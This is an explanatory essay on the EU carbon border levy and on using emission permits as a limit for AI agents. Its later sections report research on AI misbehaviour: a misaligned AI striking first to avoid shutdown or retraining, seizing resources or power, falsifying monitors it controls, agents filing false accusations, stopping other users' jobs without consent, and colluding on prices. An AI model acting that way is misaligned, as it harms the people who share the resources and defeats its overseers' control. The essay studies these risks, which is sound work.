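The EU wants to replace free allowances with a charge on imports, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism. It covers iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. Importers have had to report emissions since October 2023, and they owe money on goods that arrived from January 2026 onward. In simplified form, for each tonne of goods,

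levy = allowance price × (emissions − benchmark × share of free allowances remaining) − carbon price already paid abroad.

The benchmark is there because European plants still get free allowances, and importers would otherwise pay for emissions that their European rivals don't. As the free allowances shrink, the levy grows. Suppose a foreign plant emits 0.9 tonnes per tonne of clinker, the benchmark is 0.7 and allowances stay at €75:

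| Year | Free allowances remaining | Levy on the import | Carbon cost of the European plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 97.5% | €16.31 | €12.56 |
| 2030 | 51.5% | €40.46 | €36.71 |
| 2034 | 0% | €67.50 | €63.75 |

The importer pays €3.75 more than the European plant each year because producing the foreign clinker emits slightly more. An importer without verified emissions figures must use a default value that the EU has deliberately set high. American power companies must likewise use high substitute values when their monitors break down.

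Importers won't buy the certificates for 2026 until February 2027, so it is too early to measure the levy's effect on trade. The OECD's *What to expect from the EU Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism* concludes that the levy partly makes up for the protected industries' losses but creates problems for the European companies that buy from them. If making a tonne of steel emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide, a European machine maker could eventually pay €150 more for that steel, while imported machines aren't charged the levy. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the levy to about 180 products that contain a lot of steel or aluminium.

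The levy also doesn't help European companies sell abroad. A cement maker in Greece would pay €63.75 a tonne in 2034 even on exports to Egypt, where its competitors may pay nothing. *Carbon tariffs, emissions leakage, and production relocation* finds, in a model with one firm in a strict country and one in a lenient country, that a border charge works best with an export rebate. The EU has avoided a rebate partly because it might break World Trade Organization (WTO) rules.

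Foreign steelmakers can also send their cleanest steel to Europe and the rest elsewhere, just as electricity suppliers send their cleanest power to California. No border levy can stop other countries from burning the coal that Europe no longer uses.

### What trading partners say

India and China call the levy protectionist, and Russia began a WTO case against it in May 2025. Developing countries also object that it makes them pay for a problem that richer countries mostly caused. According to Wilton Park's *Different starting points, shared challenges* (2026), a report on a diplomatic meeting, governments that charge such levies see them as necessary for ending free allowances.

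The charge of protectionism is weak as long as importers pay on the same basis as European plants. The complaint about fairness is stronger, because the money goes to Europe. A country can keep that money by charging its own exporters for carbon. If it collects €16.31 on the clinker in the example, the EU collects nothing. But a poor country then has to adopt a climate policy that Europe chose, and its small producers have to measure their emissions well enough to satisfy European officials.

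Wilton Park's *International solutions to carbon leakage* (2026) describes how other governments are now planning or considering their own levies. E3G's *Consolidating pathways for international cooperation on carbon leakage* warns that a patchwork of schemes would create costly barriers to trade. A steel exporter, for example, might have to calculate the same emissions in several ways.

### A slower end to free allowances

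Dwyer reports that the Commission's July 2026 plan would extend free allowances for these industries to 2038 and, from 2028, restore 15 percent of the allowances they are due to lose because of the levy. The clinker plant would then keep about 59 percent of its free allowances in 2030, instead of 51.5 percent. A separate proposal would give manufacturers another €6 billion in free allowances between 2026 and 2030, S&P Global (2026) reported. That is about 76 million allowances at the price on the day of the report.

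The Commission argues that some risk of leakage remains, and the older studies can't rule this out because they cover years when allowances were cheap and mostly free. But for cement sold in Europe, extra free allowances add almost no protection against imports, because the levy falls by the same amount. In the 2030 example, costs drop by about €3.80 a tonne for both the European plant and the importer.

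Exporters would benefit, since the levy doesn't help them. Giving free allowances only for exported goods would cost much less, but it would closely resemble the rebate the EU has been trying to avoid.

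## Permits as a limit for AI that respects boundaries, 2022–2026

So far, permit holders have been companies, fishers and farmers. If one of them put an AI agent in charge of a cement works or a trawler fleet, the agent would need a rule for how much to burn or catch. Researchers who want to make AI safe by having it respect boundaries have a promising rule for bodies and homes, but they have said little about pollution such as smoke.

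Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, began a series of essays on boundaries in July 2022. He uses "boundary" to mean "the approximate causal separation of regions" in physical space or in something more abstract, such as a computer network. His examples, which Chris Lakin collected in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023), include a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard and a national border.

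Critch's formal definition uses a Markov blanket, a layer that screens off the inside of a thing from the outside. If you know the present state of a person's body, skin and senses, then knowing more about the outside world tells you almost nothing about what happens inside the body next. Roughly,

I(inside next; outside now | inside now, boundary now) ≈ 0,

where I is mutual information, the amount that one thing tells you about another. The appeal for AI safety is that an observer could in principle find such boundaries by measurement, without first settling what people value.

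David Dalrymple, who has received about £50 million from the British government for his AI safety plan, added boundaries to it in December 2022. He would isolate a very capable AI and release only plans that people could check. He hopes there is a list of features of the future that people can understand, each scored so that humanity very probably survives if all the scores stay near zero. Many of the scores would measure boundary violations. Two writers explaining the plan noted that it should prevent deaths from violence and pandemics but probably not from cancer, which develops inside the patient's own boundary.

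In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, a dialogue from early 2024, Lakin suggested to Dalrymple (known online as davidad) that protecting boundaries wouldn't be enough for safety, and that clean air and clean water, for instance, would probably need a separate specification. Dalrymple agreed.

A Markov blanket can show where a person begins, but it can't determine how much smoke he should have to inhale. Polluted air enters through the nose along with other people's breath, and the body has to keep that opening clear to breathe.

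A reader who commented on the dialogue noted that some boundaries, such as those of property or a town, depend on law and custom and "vary wildly" from place to place. The reader asked how much of a toxin one person may give another, and whether even breathing out carbon dioxide was acceptable, and found it hard to think of a single rule. But the reader also saw an advantage in accepting such boundaries, since developers could build AI to respect the ones that the law already protects.

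Critch might object to treating a permit as a boundary, since he says that by a boundary he doesn't just mean "an arbitrary constraint or social norm". A permit is closer to a social norm than to a membrane, because nothing in nature separates the last permitted tonne from the next.

Consent doesn't provide the missing boundary either. Dalrymple's example is a surgeon, who may cut into a patient who has agreed to it, but a power station would need consent from everyone who breathes its emissions.

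### Measured use and permits held

Cap-and-trade suggests how to write the separate specification. The rule below is an extrapolation from the schemes in earlier sections, not part of Critch's, Dalrymple's or Lakin's proposals. For each capped resource, in each period, an AI must keep

measured use ≤ permits held.

Suppose an AI agent runs a plant that holds 100 allowances for the year, but its production plan would emit 120 tonnes. The cost of cutting one more tonne rises by $5 for every tonne already cut, and allowances sell for $60. The agent could do any of the following:

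| Plan | Tonnes emitted | Allowances held | Extra cost | Within the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 120 | 100 | 0 | No, 20 over |
| Buy 20 allowances | 120 | 120 | $1,200 | Yes |
| Cut 20 tonnes | 100 | 100 | $1,000 | Yes |
| Cut 12 tonnes and buy 8 allowances | 108 | 108 | $840 | Yes |

The last plan is the cheapest because the agent stops reducing emissions when cutting another tonne would cost as much as an allowance, as plants A and B did in the earlier example.

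The agent has to stay within the limit even when paying the fine would be more profitable. Suppose the price of an allowance jumped to $130, the fine for each missing allowance stayed at $100, and each tonne of emissions earned the plant $150. An agent that only maximised profit would emit the 120 tonnes and pay the fine, like Sandel's rich hiker, who throws away his beer can and pays the fine for littering. The rule requires the agent to buy the allowances it needs or cut the plant's emissions.

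It also can't predict a year's emissions exactly. If its forecast has a standard deviation of 3 tonnes, it should plan for about 103 tonnes to keep the chance of exceeding 108 to no more than 5 percent. That margin is 1.65 standard deviations, the same multiple that ICES uses for mackerel. Or it could plan for 108 and buy the last few allowances it needs after the year ends, if the law allows this and someone will sell.

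An inspector can check all this with a meter reading and a registry balance, without knowing what the AI was trying to achieve or which of several million people breathed the extra 20 tonnes. The inspector can also check a plan before anyone carries it out, which suits Dalrymple's design. The score to keep at zero would be the larger of 0 and (use − permits). It is 20 for the first plan in the table and zero for the other three.

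### What a score of zero leaves out

Dalrymple needs a score of zero to mean that people are probably safe. A zero on the permit-based score means only that the AI stayed within its permits, so it protects people no better than the cap does. European ministers set most of their catch limits above the scientific advice, and an AI running a trawler fleet could obey all of those limits while the fish disappeared. The AI could compensate for a loose cap by buying allowances and cancelling them, but its owner would have to pay for them.

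Permits can't limit an AI's emissions where there is no cap. The AI must then read the boundary rule either strictly, as Rothbard did, which means it can't run a plant at all, or loosely, which gives it a reason to move its emissions to places without a cap. Californian companies that were short of money moved production to other states, and an AI running plants in many countries could do so faster.

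False measurement is a more serious problem when an AI runs the plant, because the AI may also have access to the monitor. Testing firms in China forged coal samples when a lower carbon figure was worth millions of yuan to the power company. Someone other than the AI and its owner should therefore control the monitor and choose the auditor, as in the Gujarat experiment.

The law can also change, as holders of American sulfur dioxide allowances learned in 2008, so an AI has to know which version counts. If a government triples the number of allowances it gives the plant, an AI that follows current law may emit three times as much. If the AI keeps to the old number, it is choosing its own cap, a decision that permits were supposed to leave to people.

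Finally, an AI could buy most of the permits without breaking the rule. Suppose AI-run companies in an Australian valley can pay twice as much for water as the farmers can. The farms would close, even though every sale was voluntary and every meter was accurate. A government might limit one large buyer's share, as Iceland does with its 12 percent ceiling on fishing quota, but companies with overlapping owners easily get around such a limit.

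Dividing unclaimed resources raises the question of who gets the first shares. In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, Neyman (2025) imagines an artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning an AI far more capable than people, that does little except keep the peace. The name comes from the minimal state that Nozick defended. Neyman would have the ASI block early claims to outer space, which he compares to England in 1700 trading away parts of Canada for the rest of the galaxy. A commenter pointed out that existing property rights on Earth give countries a starting point for bargaining once war is impossible, but that unclaimed resources have no equivalent. A peacekeeping ASI could protect shares, but someone else would have to allocate them, and the first holders can benefit for a long time, as Iceland's boat owners have.

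### Why would a powerful AI respect a permit?

If developers can reliably train an AI to follow the rule, the AI needs no further reason to follow it. The harder case is an AI whose training has failed and that pursues its own goals.

Sceptics expect an AI more powerful than any government to ignore permits. An allowance is an entry in a government registry, and it restrains companies because the government can punish them. Such an AI wouldn't have to fear punishment, and the Aztecs' ownership of their gold didn't stop the Spanish from taking it. Several powerful AIs might respect one another's property to avoid costly fights, but they wouldn't need to extend the same respect to people. Even an AI that followed the letter of the law could probably persuade people to sign their property away.

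The law professor Salib and the philosopher Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that the law can give AI a reason to cooperate. Under present law, AI systems are their makers' property, so an AI with the wrong goals can expect its owner to switch it off or retrain it. This gives the AI a reason to attack first, and gives people a reason to stop it before it can. Salib and Goldstein would let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue. Each trade would leave both sides slightly better off, and the prospect of many years of trade could be worth more than winning a conflict.

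In one of their examples, a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources, and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can therefore expect an average of 40 percent of the total from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each of them more.

Trade could continue even if AI became better than people at every job. An AI that is short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers, because doing the work itself would use chips it needs for something more valuable. But this works only if people don't need whatever the AI is short of. Salib and Goldstein concede that if an AI is short of energy, its incentive is to seize the world's power supply and let people "starve in the dark". They also accept that a nearly all-powerful AI would gain nothing from trade.

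This exception is serious for permits because people and AI are likely to compete for capped resources. Both would need the same river, or the same room for carbon dioxide under a cap.

*Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) models an AI that wants zinc that people own and can buy or steal it. The AI gains more by stealing unless people punish the theft. People will punish a theft only if they lose less by punishing it than they lost to the theft, so an AI might get away with many small thefts.

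If the AI is too strong to punish, its own future income may still restrain it. Let S be what it gains by taking everything once, and s what it can take in each later year, when people have little reason to produce more. Let T be what it can take every year if it leaves people enough to keep working, and δ the weight it gives to next year compared with this one. It holds back if

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

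With S at 100, s at 10 and T at 40, the discount factor δ must be at least two-thirds. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient enough, since it doesn't age. But an AI that takes 40 a year without paying isn't respecting anyone's property. In this version of the model, it never buys anything because it always gains more by taking.

Thompson considers his last case the bleakest for people because the AI has only one chance to take anything, so it has no future income to protect. But the AI can't steal zinc that nobody has mined. If people refuse to produce more than they need for themselves, a fairly patient AI will pay them in advance.

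Thompson briefly applies the argument to pollution and predicts that a patient AI would choose a sustainable level. But that level would be whatever kept people productive enough for the AI's purposes, which could be far from the legal cap. People also can't withhold the atmosphere until the AI pays, as they can with zinc. He also suggests that people could pay an indifferent AI to pollute less. This is Coase's bargain with all of humanity in the laundry's place, and the free riding that Crocker described would make the money hard to raise.

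In this model, only a credible threat of punishment gives the AI a reason to stop at 100 tonnes in particular. Permits therefore look like a reasonable limit on AI only if a government can still fine it or shut it down.

### AI agents around a shared stock

Thompson's argument for restraint also depends on patience, which language models have often not shown in experiments. In GovSim, a simulation that Giorgio Piatti and colleagues published in 2024, groups of language-model agents shared a renewable resource such as a fishery, and most of the groups failed to preserve it.

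Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, looked for the point where this failure begins. Four agents, all copies of the same model, managed electricity for four users, who had a surplus by day and a shortage at night. After using its own battery, each agent still needed 2.75 kilowatt-hours a night from a shared reserve, or 11 in total. Like Schaefer's fish population, the reserve refilled fastest when half full. The researchers told the agents that heavy use could reduce the reserve's future capacity, but didn't tell them to preserve it.

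They ran each of three models ten times, for 24 rounds, at four refill rates. The last column shows how far the reserve fell, on average, below the level at which it refills fastest:

| Fastest refill, kWh a round | Demand, kWh a round | Average shortfall, range across models |
|---|---|---|
| 13.75 | 11 | None |
| 11.00 | 11 | Almost none |
| 10.00 | 11 | 13–36% |
| 9.17 | 11 | 39–58% |

The agents could have avoided this. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what selfish users would do under the same conditions. Users who gave each round 95 percent of the weight of the one before would keep the reserve healthy in all four cases. At 90 percent, the average shortfall in the last case would be 58 percent, the same as for the worst of the three models.

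In the last row, a quota of 2.29 kilowatt-hours per agent would have matched the refill. Each agent would have had to give up only 0.46 kilowatt-hours, less than 5 percent of its total demand at night. But the experiment included no quotas, and the agents couldn't talk or trade.

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let the agents make their own laws. Five agents shared a lake that held up to 100 units of fish, and the fish they left doubled each round up to that limit. Each agent needed 7 units a round to survive. The agents wrote their laws as short computer programs, tested them and voted on them, and the simulation enforced the laws that the majority passed.

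When the lake could supply 50 units a round and the group needed 35, self-government seemed to help. Nobody starved in 75 percent of the runs with laws, compared with 52.5 percent of those without. There were only 40 runs of each kind, and the difference is no longer statistically significant once corrected for the six comparisons Rehm made (p = 0.211).

Nearly half of the proposed laws set caps on catches, and the agents passed 35 percent of these. The caps applied to each agent separately, so they were individual quotas, though the agents couldn't sell them to each other. By default, the simulation took back everything an agent caught above its cap. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the caps from that of other laws, such as welfare payments.

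Laws made almost no difference when the lake shrank until it could supply only 28 units, enough for four agents. At least one agent starved in 97.5 percent of runs with laws and in every run without them. The agents often proposed removing a member but seldom agreed to it. Rehm then put different versions of one removal law to the vote. Agents approved it 8 percent of the time when it named a member to be removed immediately, and 55 percent of the time when it named nobody and set the removal for later. Fisheries ministers have also found it easier to postpone painful cuts.

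Starting the group with 100 units in a common treasury helped more than laws did, raising the share of runs without starvation to 27.5 percent. Letting the models reason at greater length raised it by the same amount, but those groups survived by removing members, whereas groups that started with savings usually kept all five.

### Enforcement by other agents

Nobody could cheat in Rehm's lake. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) instead allowed cheating and relied on agents to report each other. One of its three settings was a fishery with 4 to 20 agents. The fishery's rules, adapted from a United Nations code, called for sustainable fishing and honest reports. Half the agents were bad, either trained on harmful advice and insecure code or told to win at all costs. In the simplest version, one report was enough to expel the accused agent.

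In the fishery, the badly trained agents mostly reported real offenders, perhaps because expelling someone who overfishes leaves more fish for everyone else. The agents told to win made so many false reports that most of the group was expelled within three rounds. In the other two settings, which simulated advertising and chatbot companies, even the badly trained agents often accused innocent competitors.

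The most reliable remedy that Ye and Steinhardt tested gives each agent a reputation of

(2 + v)/(3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f)),

where v is the number of its reports that proved true, f the number that proved false, and k the severity of the penalty. Everyone starts at 2/3, which is just enough for one report to trigger a check. With k at 3, an agent with one true report and two false ones drops to 3/13, and it takes three such agents to trigger a check. The system came first or second in 11 of 12 tests. In the fishery with agents told to win, it scored 1.91 on a scale where expelling agents at random scores 1, while the simplest version scored 0.81.

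Another language model had to judge whether each report was true, since agents can disagree about what counts as sustainable fishing. Quotas would make many of these reports easy to check. The agents in this fishery could already see each other's catches, so if one had a quota of 50 fish and took 60, anyone could see that it had taken 10 too many, and anyone could disprove a false accusation of overfishing the same way.

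### Separate users and one budget

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied something closer to ordinary office work. Between 4 and 16 researchers each had an AI agent, and all of them drew on one overnight budget for computing that was too small for all their jobs. The study compared these teams with a single agent that served everyone:

| Model | Separate agents, no messages | Separate agents with messages | One agent for everyone |
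|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 7% | 30% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2% | 12% | 32% |

Each figure is the value of the finished work as a share of the best possible result. In larger teams, many agents did nothing. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen.

Some agents crossed boundaries in the ordinary sense by stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without consent. Agents using GPT and Qwen models did this about four to seven times per run, while those using Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually produced more valuable work than runs of the same task without it. When nobody has divided a budget, an agent that leaves other people's jobs alone may have to let a trivial job use up what an urgent one needs.

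Tradable shares might solve this, because the user with the urgent job could buy part of someone else's budget. Paliskara and colleagues instead added a team leader, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. Teams with a leader did better than teams without one at every size. In groups of four and eight users, teams whose leader was told to rank jobs by value did better than even the single agent that served everyone.

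### AI agents as bidders

None of these four experiments from 2026 lets agents buy and sell quotas, so they don't test whether trading would help. Research on language models in other markets gives some reason for concern. In 2024 Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found that models setting prices for competing firms charged more than they would under real competition, without being told to collude. The researchers reported that the result extends to auctions, where bidders collude by bidding low.

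Low bids at a permit auction wouldn't push emissions above the cap. In the two-plant example, the government earns $7,500 by selling 100 permits at $75. If AI agents bid for both plants and the price settled at $40, the government would earn $4,000, and total emissions would still be 100 tonnes. Collusion among sellers could do more harm, because small companies that needed permits would have to pay too much or close.

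California's holding limit wouldn't necessarily catch collusion of this kind, because it relies on corporate connections between companies. Two rival power companies with no common owner may use the same AI model to bid. If copies of the model tend to make the same choices, they could move the price together without either company exceeding its limit or communicating with the other.
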